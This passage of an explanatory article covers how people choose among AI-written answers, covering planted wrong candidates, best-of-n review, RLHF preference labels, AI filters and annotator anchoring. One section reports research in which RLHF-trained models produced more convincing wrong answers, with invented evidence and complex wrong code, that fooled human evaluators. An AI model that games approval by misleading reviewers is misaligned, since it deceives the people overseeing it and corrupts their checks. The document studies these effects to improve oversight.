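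Fillers helped in the simulations when they closely resembled the culprit, but not enough to explain the results for suspects shown alone. The version of the model that fitted Wetmore and colleagues' lineup results well predicted that people would identify an innocent suspect shown alone 11.1 percent of the time, but they did so 41.3 percent of the time. The model fitted much better once simulated witnesses differed in how strict they were. The fit improved because these differences made decisions about single faces worse while hardly affecting lineups, not because fillers absorbed more errors. Lineup decisions depend on the best of six matches, which makes them less sensitive to how strict the witness is.

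Other data suggest that fillers work in large part by drawing mistaken picks away from innocent suspects. In an experiment by Colloff and colleagues with almost 9,000 people, each culprit had a distinctive mark, such as the black eye mentioned earlier. The table uses counts from *A validation of the two-high threshold eyewitness identification model* to compare lineups that covered the area of the mark on every face with lineups in which only the suspect had the mark.

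| Lineup | Culprit present: picked culprit / filler | Culprit absent: picked innocent suspect / anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Area covered on every face | 29% / 35% | 9% / 53% |
| Only the suspect has the mark | 57% / 19% | 36% / 57% |

The fair lineup reduced picks of the innocent suspect from 36 to 9 percent, which is a great improvement for the police. But the share of people who wrongly picked someone fell only from 57 to 53 percent, and correct picks fell by half. The fillers mostly moved the errors to people the police knew were innocent, and on an AI list there is no benefit in moving errors from one wrong candidate to another.

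Colloff and Wixted's experiment provides better evidence that fillers improve judgement, because the fillers helped even though participants could not pick them. Both effects are therefore probably real, but only the improvement in judgement applies to an ordinary AI list.

### Planting candidates known to be wrong

A designer can plant wrong candidates in the shortlist to recreate the protection that fillers give. For code, the designer could take a working patch, add a bug that a hidden test detects, and place the altered patch among the AI's patches without a label. If the reviewer picks the planted patch, the system blocks it and sends the case to someone else.

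Planted candidates can also be used to estimate how many errors reviewers miss. Suppose each of 1,000 lists has three patches from the AI and one planted patch, and reviewers pick the planted one 50 times. If the AI's wrong patches are as likely to fool reviewers, each has the same 5% chance of being picked. Reviewers then accept about 100 of the AI's wrong patches if every list contains one right patch, and about 150 if no list does. The estimate is too low if the planted bugs are easier to spot than the AI's own, so the designer should model the planted bugs on mistakes the AI has made.

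This protection turns some right answers into wrong ones. If the weak chooser from the section on set size, whose weight w is 9, must pick something, adding a planted candidate to a list of three reduces their pick accuracy from 82 to 75 percent. Most of the picks that go to the planted candidate would otherwise have been correct.

| Coverage of the original list | Right picks lost per 100 lists | Unnoticed wrong picks prevented per 100 lists |
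|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6.1 | 3.9 |
| 0.50 | 3.4 | 13.3 |

When the AI's lists often omit the right answer, planting a candidate on every list catches many errors that nobody would otherwise see. When the lists usually include it, planting does more harm than good unless wrong answers have serious consequences or the second reviewer recovers most of the lost cases. The planted candidate also takes time to read, and if it replaces one of the AI's candidates, the list is less likely to include the right answer.

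Planting known-wrong candidates in a small random share of lists limits these drawbacks and still shows how often reviewers accept bad work, but it doesn't protect the lists without a planted candidate. White and colleagues suggest that passport offices do the opposite and insert known matches into the lists officers see at work, which would show how often officers miss a right candidate.

Reviewers should know that some lists contain planted candidates, but not which ones. Otherwise, someone who finds a deliberate bug may report it as an AI failure or stop trusting the system. The system must also block every planted patch that a reviewer approves, because the reviewer won't know it is dangerous.

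## Choosing among AI answers: best-of-n review and preference labels

People choose among AI-written outputs for two main reasons. Some need an output to use, like a programmer who asks for four versions of a code change and merges the best. Others are labellers, who choose so that AI developers can train models on their choices. A bad pick by the programmer spoils one piece of work, but a labeller's bad habits can end up in the model.

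### Picking one answer to use

In coding tools, best-of-n review with a person making the final choice works roughly as follows.

1. The developer describes a task and says how many attempts the tool should make, or which models should try it.
2. The tool runs the attempts separately, so that they don't interfere with each other.
3. Some tools then have an AI judge compare the results and recommend one.
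4. The developer reads the changes, perhaps runs the tests, and picks one to merge.

OpenAI's *Command line options*, a reference page for Codex, gives a range of one to four attempts, with one as the default. The code editor Cursor has a command that gives the same task to several models at once, each working in its own copy of the project. Cursor's *Worktrees* page says that the command only compares the results, so the user must choose one and merge it.

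Cursor 2.2, released in late 2025, added an AI judge. After all the attempts finish, the judge marks one as the best and explains why. It checks the logic of each solution against the rest of the code, but doesn't specifically look for small changes, good style or low cost. In version 3, an AI agent comments on the results, and the user can pick one or ask the agent to merge parts of several.

One user complained on Cursor's forum that the attempts sometimes had very different file names and structures, which made them hard for a person to compare. People may also combine candidates instead of choosing one. *Grounded Copilot* (2022), a study of programmers using the coding assistant Copilot, found that several of them often took only fragments from its list of suggestions, and one combined parts of different suggestions. A list can therefore be useful even if none of its candidates is right.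 But a combined version may fail even if each of the originals passed its tests.

### Turning comparisons into a reward model

Labellers' choices usually reach a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

1. Developers collect prompts and have a model write two or more outputs for each.
2. A labeller reads the outputs for a prompt and picks the best or ranks them all.
3. The developers train a reward model, which gives any output a score, to score the preferred outputs higher.
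4. They then train the original model to write outputs that the reward model scores highly.

If the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), it predicts that a labeller will prefer A with probability

**e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))**

This is the logit rule from the section on set size, with e^r as the weight of each output. If A and B have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred. If A scores 1 higher, its predicted chance is 73 percent, and if it scores 2 higher, 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the labels as well as possible.

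*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this method to train simulated robots and Atari-playing programs. People compared pairs of video clips lasting one or two seconds, taking three to five seconds per pair on average. Because people occasionally slip up even when one clip is far better, the researchers assumed a 10 percent chance that a person answers at random. The predicted probability that a person prefers a given clip therefore never exceeds 95 percent.

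Text takes longer to judge than a two-second clip. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had labellers pick the best of four outputs to spread the effort of reading each prompt over more options. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that labellers ranked four to nine outputs per prompt for InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions.

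Several recent public projects ask people to compare two answers at a time. *Copilot Arena* (2025) describes an editor extension that shows programmers two code completions, one above the other in random order, and records which they accept. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) uses that data, along with paired answers to coding questions and paired edits to existing code. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which is about how assistants should use what they remember about a person, participants compared two replies on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better".

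### What a ranking of k outputs is worth

A ranking of k outputs contains k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for four outputs and 36 for nine. Picking only the best of four gives three comparisons, because it leaves the other three unranked against each other.

The comparisons from one ranking carry less information than the same number of separate ones. If a labeller ranks A above B and B above C, A must also rank above C, so the third comparison adds nothing. Ranking four outputs gives six comparisons but has only 24 possible results, whereas six separate yes-or-no answers have 64 possible combinations. One mistake in a ranking can also make several comparisons wrong. A labeller who is fooled by the worst of nine outputs and ranks it first gets all eight of its comparisons wrong.

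This caused a problem for Ouyang and colleagues. When they shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, meaning that it learned the particular examples instead of what made them good. Each output had appeared in up to eight comparisons, so the model could train on the same text eight times in one pass. Ouyang and colleagues solved this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt together, which also took less computation because the model had to score each output only once.

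*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, adds that developers typically average the comparisons within each prompt. Otherwise, a prompt with nine outputs would count six times as much as one with four. A team that ranks nine outputs for each of 1,000 prompts gets 36,000 comparisons, but if it treats them as independent, its margins of error will be much too small.

Ziegler and colleagues showed four outputs to save reading time, and Ouyang and colleagues used longer rankings to collect comparisons faster. Neither reason concerns how accurately people judge. No published experiment seems to have randomly varied the number, order or similarity of AI-written texts or code changes and measured how well people chose among them. Copilot Arena shuffles completions to protect its results from position effects, but an experiment on how order affects accuracy would also have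 to establish which completion was better. For now, advice on these choices has to come from research on faces, fingerprints and fixed sets of labels, and from mathematical models.

### Near-ties

Labellers disagree most when two outputs are almost equally good. The reward model's formula gives a rough estimate of how much they disagree, assuming that two labellers judge independently and that the scores reflect true quality.

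| Difference in score | One labeller picks the better output | Two labellers agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% (no better output) | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |

The InstructGPT labellers agreed with each other on 73 percent of comparisons. If all the pairs had been equally difficult, each labeller would have picked the generally preferred output about 84 percent of the time, so even a perfect reward model could have predicted only about 84 percent of individual labels. The actual reward models predicted 72 percent of labels from the labellers whose choices they were trained on, and 70 percent of labels from other labellers.

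People agree less often when choosing among four options because there are more ways to differ. Ziegler and colleagues agreed among themselves on the best of four about 60 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. They agreed with their hired labellers only 38 percent of the time when choosing the most positive text and 46 percent when choosing the best summary. They attribute the disagreement partly to the outputs being very similar, since one model wrote them all.

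People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* returned after three days to judge the same pairs, and preferred the same reply in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. With so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57 to 79 percent. Labels of "slightly better" were less consistent, so the researchers tested models only on pairs where someone had found one reply much better. These pairs make the test less noisy but also easier, so a good result is little evidence of how well a model judges close calls.

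A labeller who has to choose between near-equal outputs may pick the longer one. Suppose 300 of 1,000 pairs are near-ties and labellers pick the longer output in 70 percent of them. The data then contain 210 choices for length and 90 against, and the reward model will learn to favour length slightly. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares ways of judging legal work, suggests that this risk is real. Annotators preferred the higher-quality output 66.9 percent of the time, but about two-thirds of that advantage over chance was associated with length. Without that part, the figure would be about 56 percent. Some of the extra length may have been useful, because good legal analysis has to cover exceptions and unusual cases.

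A tie option lets labellers avoid such choices. Christiano and colleagues let people say that two clips were equally good or that they couldn't compare them. They counted a tie as half a preference for each clip and dropped the pairs that people couldn't compare. But a labeller in a hurry can call everything a tie. Having a second labeller check a sample of ties would show how often that happens.

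*PairPref* (2026) uses a different design, in which two annotators marked every reply they considered acceptable and could also mark none. This suits questions with several good answers, and it keeps a poor reply from winning just because the others are worse. The annotators still marked exactly the same replies in only 62 percent of 400 cases, although they agreed in 99 percent of cases on the simpler question of whether a user's stated preference was relevant to the situation.

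### How much do unreliable labels matter?

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people would notice if their choices were reversed. Fifty people compared pairs of AI responses and explained each choice on a separate page. On four of each person's trials, that page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. People failed to notice 91 percent of these swaps. One participant, after choosing between two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star, praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", although it contained errors.

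So a written explanation is weak evidence that a label is right. The original choice may still have had a reason behind it, because people saw only one response on the explanation page and may have forgotten which one they had picked.

Wu then reversed some of the labels in an existing dataset and trained reward models on the result. With 10 percent of the labels reversed at random, the models' accuracy on pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses was more sensitive, halving when 16 percent of the labels were wrong for one model and when 33 percent were wrong for a larger one. A team that checks only accuracy could therefore miss a lot of the damage from wrong labels.

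Reversing the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the closest scores did far more harm than reversing those on the 30 percent with the clearest difference. This suggests that teams should take special care with close calls, but the experiment probably exaggerates the harm from mislabelling them. It reversed every label in the closest group, whereas labellers who guessed would get only about half wrong.

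### When several answers share a mistake

A reviewer who sees three of four AI answers agree may take the agreement as confirmation that those answers are correct. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the answers' errors are independent.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70 percent of the time, and there is only one wrong answer it might give instead. If it makes its mistakes independently, four answers that all agree are right with probability

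**0.7⁴ / (0.7⁴ + 0.3⁴) = 0.97**

Now suppose that the model gets 30 percent of questions wrong and repeats the same mistake on every attempt. All four answers agree, but they still have a 70 percent chance of being right, so the reviewer learns no more from four answers than from one. Samples from one model usually fall between these extremes, because they differ in small choices but come from the same training.

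In *Grounded Copilot*, programmers seemed to think that Copilot was more confident when its suggestions repeated each other. Some looked through several suggestions, saw that they all called the same method, and accepted the first one. They may well have been right about the confidence, since a model that gives a high probability to one continuation will produce it often. But a model that has learned an outdated method can repeat that method in every suggestion.

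Repetition affects labelling too. If all four outputs contain the same false claim, ranking them can't train the reward model to penalize it, because the preferred outputs contain it too. The labeller needs a way to flag the claim, or a fifth output from another source.

Using several models, as Cursor's command does, should reduce shared mistakes but may not remove them. *Reach Into The CHOIR* (Wigler and Tsfasman, 2026) calls it "false plurality" when several systems seem to offer independent views but return the same familiar answer. In the study, nine models from different developers listed ideas for 100 open-ended prompts, and the lists agreed more than chance would predict on 93. The overlap averaged 6.5 times the chance level for narrow prompts but was only slightly above chance for the broadest. Most of these prompts had no right answer, so the study doesn't show how often different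 models make the same error.

### What happens when an AI filters the answers first

An AI has usually already selected the answers that reach a reviewer, which changes the errors the reviewer faces. Suppose that of 100 answers, 20 are right, 75 are plainly wrong and 5 are convincingly wrong. A reviewer who can spot only plain errors would catch 75 of the 80 wrong answers. If an AI filter first removes every answer that doesn't look right, the reviewer sees 25 answers and catches none of the 5 wrong ones.

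| | Answers the reviewer reads | Share of them that are right | Wrong answers the reviewer catches | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 20% | 75 of 80 | 80% |
| Filter | 25 | 80% | 0 of 5 | 80% |

The filter has raised the accuracy of the answers the reviewer sees from 20 to 80 percent, and the reviewer's check no longer improves it. The reviewer is no worse at the job than before, but the filter has already removed the 75 bad answers the reviewer could have caught. This saves the reviewer from reading them but leaves the same 5 errors in the result.

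All 5 errors that remain after filtering get past the reviewer. A team that measured the reviewer before installing the filter might expect fewer than one to get through, and 98 percent of accepted answers to be right, because the reviewer caught 94 percent of wrong answers then.

Best-of-n selection has a similar effect, which grows with n. Suppose each answer to a question independently has a 20 percent chance of being right, a 5 percent chance of being convincingly wrong and a 75 percent chance of being plainly wrong. The system writes n answers and shows the reviewer one that looks right, if any does.

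| Answers generated | Shown answer is right | Convincingly wrong | Plainly wrong | Share of errors the reviewer can catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 94% |
| 3 | 46% | 12% | 42% | 78% |
| 8 | 72% | 18% | 10% | 36% |
| 16 | 79% | 20% | 1% | 5% |

Generating more answers is worthwhile here because it raises accuracy from 20 to 79 percent. But accuracy can never pass 80 percent, because the system can't distinguish right answers from convincing wrong ones. Generating more answers also quadruples the share of convincing errors.

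The selection score can't reveal this ceiling. Wu had a model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and used the damaged reward models to pick the best. Reversing half of the training labels leaves no information in them. The responses selected by the model trained on those labels were no better than random ones, according to a reward model trained on the original labels. Yet the damaged model's score for its selection kept rising as the number of responses grew, because the highest of 64 scores is nearly always higher than the highest of 4, whatever the scores measure.

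Factors unrelated to quality also affect AI judges' choices. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested AI judges in several languages, showing them each pair of responses in both orders. The judges chose whichever response came first both times in 15.0 percent of comparisons, and whichever came second in 4.2 percent, so the order decided the result in about a fifth of cases. Most of the judges tested for bias towards responses from related models also showed it, typically by 5 to 11 percentage points.

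Averaging a judge's results over both orders of the responses helps, but *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that it also makes the judge look less able to tell good responses from bad. If a judge picks the first of two equally good responses 90 percent of the time, its measured sensitivity to small differences in quality drops to about 36 percent of the true value. A designer choosing a judge for a filter should therefore estimate each judge's position bias separately, to avoid discarding one that is good at recognising quality.

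### Does training on human approval make errors harder to spot?

A filter chooses among answers a model has already written, but RLHF changes what the model writes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats best-of-n selection and training as two ways of moving towards high-reward outputs. If people approve of some wrong answers because those answers are convincing, training could make the model produce more of them.

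Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the question-answering task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but at about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on average, it was too long for most people to read in that time. In the programming task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

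In each task, the evaluators judged outputs for 250 questions without knowing whether the model had written them before or after RLHF. For question answering, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, a general one trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare AI answers, and a specific one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, evaluators had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

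| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, evaluators approved outputs more often, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. With the specific reward, evaluators were less accurate after RLHF than a coin toss. The last column counts only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the rise there means that the trained model's wrong answers to the same questions had become more persuasive. The rise can't be due to the model fixing its plain errors and leaving the convincing ones, as a filter does.

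Evaluators put in at least as much effort with the trained model. They used the full three minutes for questions in both cases, and they spent slightly longer on its programs and wrote a few more tests. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used more plausible invented evidence. Its wrong programs had more complicated logic and fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all of them. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the outputs improved and misled people far less often.

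### The main objection

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but argue that this experiment exaggerated it. They examined the code and found that the question-answering model usually saw only the beginning of each story during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 percent of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so the model had little chance to learn to be right. The reward models saw none of the story, so the reward could only reflect how convincing an argument sounded.

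To test this, Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, giving both models the full story. They also switched to a newer language model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas it had stayed near 50 percent in the original setup. When they kept the new model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story mattered a lot. But even with the shortened stories, the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not recur, so something other than the missing text also contributed to it.

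Wen and colleagues told the critics that they limited the information deliberately, because human evaluation is often limited in the same way. This is true of many labelling jobs, but it doesn't explain why the model being trained should also lack the story. The original paper didn't mention either restriction.

The critics didn't repeat the human experiment, so they haven't shown that people judge a properly trained model's errors any better. They also didn't retrain models with the specific reward or on the programming task, where the cuts were less severe and affected about a third of the problem descriptions. The results from Wen and colleagues are therefore good evidence that a model can become more persuasive without becoming more accurate when its reward can't distinguish persuasive answers from accurate ones, but they are weak evidence of how often or how strongly ordinary RLHF has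 this effect. The evaluators also judged one output at a time, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have chosen from a list.

Later work gives only indirect support. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF increased evaluators' satisfaction with a model's responses but also made them more misleading, with more empty rhetoric, vague wording and unverified claims. The paper measured the model's language, not whether people became worse at spotting errors.

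### Giving the reviewer a different check

In the filter example, reading the 25 remaining answers the same way as before does not improve accuracy. But with 75 fewer answers to read, the reviewer can spend four times as long on each. If this is enough to catch 3 of the 5 convincing errors, 91 percent of the accepted answers will be right instead of 80 percent.

An AI critique could help reviewers decide where to spend that time. Suppose a second AI looks for errors in the 25 answers and flags 3 of the 5 wrong ones, along with 4 of the 20 right ones. A reviewer who rejects every flagged answer keeps 16 right answers and 2 wrong ones, for 89 percent accuracy, but discards 4 right answers. If the reviewer instead checks the 7 flagged answers closely and judges them all correctly, 20 right answers and 2 wrong ones remain.

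Wen and colleagues list possible aids including critiques, AI-written test cases, debates between AI systems and splitting a task into smaller parts. They note that researchers had tested few of these methods on subtle, misleading errors. A critic that finds only plain errors may add nothing if a filter has already removed them. A critic built from the same model as the filter may also accept the same wrong answers.

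Wen and colleagues also tried to detect misleading programs from the model's internal activity. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but on the RLHF-trained model it did little better than guessing. A designer should therefore test any aid on errors that have already fooled reviewers.

For code, the simplest aid is a better set of tests. The evaluators wrote only a handful for each program, while the dataset has an average of 34 per problem, including cases the evaluators didn't think of. For written answers, reviewers can check the evidence. By searching the passage for a quotation, they can find out in seconds whether the model invented it, even if it fits the argument well.

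## How to measure what the chooser adds

Teams often judge an AI system by the share of its answers that reviewers agree with. If the reviewers saw the AI's answers before giving their own, a high share can mean either that the AI is accurate or that the reviewers copied it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how large this problem can be when people see a model's suggestions while labeling text.

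The experiment had 410 participants, recruited online, who produced more than 7,000 annotations. Most of the work used excerpts from recorded conversations in New York about health and vaccination, with 20 possible labels, such as "Not wanting to get the virus". A smaller replication used conversations from Boston. Some participants worked without help, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, either as text below the excerpt or already highlighted on the form. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

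The suggestions didn't save time. On the New York excerpts, people took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, although they may have spent some of the added time answering an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. People who saw suggestions generally felt more confident, but they failed the comprehension checks about as often as people who didn't see any.

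Without help, the groups of five chose 40 percent of the labels that GPT-4 had picked, but when they could see GPT-4's labels, they chose 81 to 87 percent. The label "Basing decisions on data" went from 4 excerpts to 19, enough to change a researcher's account of why people in these conversations got vaccinated.

### Why the model's score goes up

Schroeder and colleagues then scored each model against the human labels using a weighted version of F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's uses of a label that are correct. Recall is the share of excerpts that the model labels correctly among those that should have the label.

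**F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)**

Suppose a model applies a label to 20 of 200 excerpts and unaided people apply it to 10, with 6 excerpts in common. Precision is 6/20, or 0.30, recall is 6/10, or 0.60, and F1 is 0.40. Simple accuracy is 91 percent, because the model and the people both leave most excerpts unlabeled. F1 doesn't count those agreements, which makes it more useful for rare labels.

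Now suppose the people see the model's labels and accept 10 more of them. They now apply the label to 20 excerpts, and the model also labeled 16 of these. Precision and recall are both 0.80, so F1 doubles to 0.80, although the model's output hasn't changed.

In the experiment, GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against labels from unaided people and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The largest increase was GPT-4's on a label about health education and support, from 0.20 to 0.76. Scoring a model against the aided labels is circular because people took many of those labels from the model. If they had accepted every suggestion, the model would have scored a perfect 1.00 however bad it was.

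Circular scoring can also change which of two systems looks better. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) tested two parsers, programs that mark the grammatical structure of sentences. Trained students made three answer keys for the same 360 sentences, one from scratch, one by correcting the first parser's output, and one by correcting the second's.

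| Answer key | Parser A's score | Parser B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Made by people from scratch | 82% | 82% |
| Corrected from parser A's output | 89% | 85% |
| Corrected from parser B's output | 84% | 88% |

Each parser scored higher than the other on the key made from its own output. Both also scored higher on the other's key than on the human one, because the parsers made some of the same choices and the students left many of them unchanged.

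### When following the model is correct

People may follow a model because it is right. If the model flags things that unaided annotators overlook, the assisted labels are better, and the model's higher score is closer to the truth. In the Duolingo project described earlier, Gao and colleagues found that the model sometimes flagged sentences that annotators had missed, such as an Italian one meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!"

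*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence on samples from four public datasets, whose labels state whether one text is factually consistent with another. The combined judgement of several language models differed from 18 to 39 percent of the labels. Two of the researchers then judged the disputed cases without seeing the labels or the models' answers, and sided with the models in 28 to 62 percent of them, depending on the dataset. When the models' confidence was above 95 percent, the original label was wrong over two-thirds of the time.

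This is good evidence that some apparent model errors are errors in the answer key. But Nahum and colleagues rechecked only the disagreements, so any mistake the models shared with the original label stayed in the key and was scored as correct. A team that corrects its answer key should also recheck a random sample of the agreements.

People who recheck the answer key shouldn't see the model's answer. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two adjudicators saw the explanations of both models under test. When the adjudicators couldn't agree, the answer was decided by a majority vote among five labels, two of which came from the models. The resulting answer key isn't independent evidence that the models were right.

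Berzak and colleagues had judges compare a human-made answer key with keys made by correcting parsers' output, without telling them which was which. Where the keys differed, the judges preferred the human-made version 57 to 64 percent of the time, so correcting the parsers' output produced worse labels on balance.

Such checks are much harder for subjective tasks. The people who labelled the New York conversations agreed with each other only weakly or moderately, so there was no settled right answer to compare with. GPT-4's labels matched Llama's more closely (an F1 of 0.62) than either model's labels matched those of unaided people. The models may have applied the labels more consistently than people did, or misapplied them in the same way. A blind panel could choose between the assisted and unassisted labels, but that would only show which interpretation the panel preferred. The experiment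 therefore shows that suggestions strongly influence people's labels, but not that the assisted labels are worse.

Settling what a label means before anyone sees the model's output can reduce the problem. Dietz (2026) proposes in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that experts write down what information matters and that the AI only check whether an answer contains it. Even labels from unaided people are an imperfect standard, because people can share a bias. *AltRA-Test* (2026) presents a way to check whether a model labels better than a person. In its simulations, the better model passed every time when it shared the people's bias, but only about 90 percent of the time when only the people were biased.

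### Do suggestions make people more accurate?

AI suggestions clearly helped in a randomised study by Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*. Seventeen clinical trial staff read cancer patients' notes and recorded side effects of immunotherapy. Each worked on some notes alone and on others with labels already filled in by an AI system. The median time per note was 428 seconds without the labels and 242 seconds with them. Staff graded the severity of all six side effects correctly on 26 percent of notes with the labels and 19 percent without them, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Their accuracy in recording whether the doctor blamed the immunotherapy improved more clearly, from 86 to 93 percent.

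Agreement between staff members rose far more than accuracy did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it went from 0.22 to 0.85 for severity grades on one set of notes and from 0.51 to 0.82 on the other. Agreement is perfect even if everyone accepts the same wrong grade, so this rise is little evidence that the grades were better. Gallifant and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't distinguish better consistency from complacency. To do that, researchers have to look separately at the cases the AI got wrong.

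In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked people recruited online to judge whether sentences written by the Gemini model were accurate. Some people had no help, and others had one of nine kinds of help from an AI fact-checker. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right only 60.5 percent of the time.

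When the AI fact-checker's verdict was right, showing people only its search results and quotations raised their accuracy from 71 to 79 percent. When its verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64 percent with this help and 62 percent without it, so the help did no detectable harm. Other participants also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict. They were about 85 percent accurate when the AI was right but less accurate than unaided people when it was wrong, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Measuring only overall accuracy would have missed both the benefit and the harm of the full explanation.

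The benefit of seeing only the evidence disappeared in a later round, after the participants had more practice. By then, the full explanation with a confidence score made people less accurate than working alone did. An audit result can therefore go out of date as reviewers improve, even if the AI stays the same.

Studies in this area often find little change in overall accuracy. *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding* reports a 13-week randomised trial in which ten specialists assigned diagnosis codes to hospital records. AI help reduced their coding time, but accuracy stayed about the same. This could mean that the help changed few codes or that it corrected as many errors as it introduced.

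### People miss some kinds of error more than others

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with one figure that supposedly came from an AI, and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers wrote the wrong figures themselves to imitate errors that language models make. They counted how often people accepted a wrong figure and, separately, how often they rejected a correct one.

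People caught 82 percent of the figures with wrong digits and about 77 percent of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of those that broke the rules for valid values. So a reviewer's error rate depends heavily on which errors the AI makes, and a test with obvious errors will overstate reviewers' accuracy.

People rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right, if rejecting one meant the extra work of typing in the correct figure. People with more favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference. The experiment can't show whether people would have done better without a suggestion, because everyone saw one.

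The effect of attributing a suggestion to AI can also depend on the direction of the error. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work that deserved either 8 or 2 out of 10, with a proposed grade of 5 attributed to either a colleague or an AI. When the proposed grade was too low, teachers' own grades were off by an average of 1.6 points if they thought it came from an AI and 1.4 if they thought it came from a colleague. After statistical adjustment, the estimated difference was 0.3 points, or 22 percent. When the proposed grade was too high, its supposed source made no clear difference. An audit of AI-assisted grading should therefore include errors in both directions.

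An AI's influence on labels matters more for some uses than for others. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) had professional assessors at NIST judge how relevant passages were to search queries, with or without seeing GPT-4o's grades. For individual queries, the ranking of search systems correlated more closely with the ranking from GPT-4o's own grades when assessors had seen those grades (0.72) than when they had judged a similar selection of passages without them (0.62). Averaged over all the queries, the correlations were nearly the same, at 0.87 and 0.89 respectively. The comparison is rough because each method covered a different set of about 30 queries. It suggests that labels can shift towards the AI's without much effect on which search systems look best overall, but training a model on the individual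 labels would still pass on the shift.

### An audit with four arms

To find out what reviewers add, a team needs to try several ways of working on cases whose right answers it has established independently.

1. **Draw a random sample of real cases.** The sample should have passed through the same AI filters as everyday work, because errors that survive a filter are harder to catch.

2. **Establish the right answers.** For code, this could mean an extensive test suite that the reviewers can't see. For factual questions, it could mean checking the sources. For labels, it means experts who see neither the AI's ranking nor the reviewers' picks. They should judge every candidate on the list, so that the team knows when the right answer was lower down or missing.

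3. **Run the four arms.** In one, the team simply scores the AI's first pick. In the other three, people work alone, with the AI's ranked list, or with the same list in random order. Each reviewer should work in all three human arms, on different cases that the team assigns at random, so that a few unusually good reviewers can't tip the result.

4. **Count rescues and losses separately.** A rescue is a case in which the AI's first pick was wrong and the person's final answer is right. This is broader than the rescue rate in earlier sections, which covered only lists with no right answer. A loss is a case in which the AI's first pick was right and the person's final answer is wrong.

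The arms answer different questions when compared in pairs.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Person with ranked list, against AI's first pick | What the person adds to the AI |
| Person with ranked list, against person alone | What the AI's list adds to the person |
| Person with shuffled list, against person with ranked list | The effect of removing the AI's order |

For code, the arm in which people work alone takes the most effort, since a programmer has to write each patch from scratch. A team can run this arm on fewer cases but shouldn't leave it out, because reviewers with a list might beat the AI and still do worse than they would have without one.

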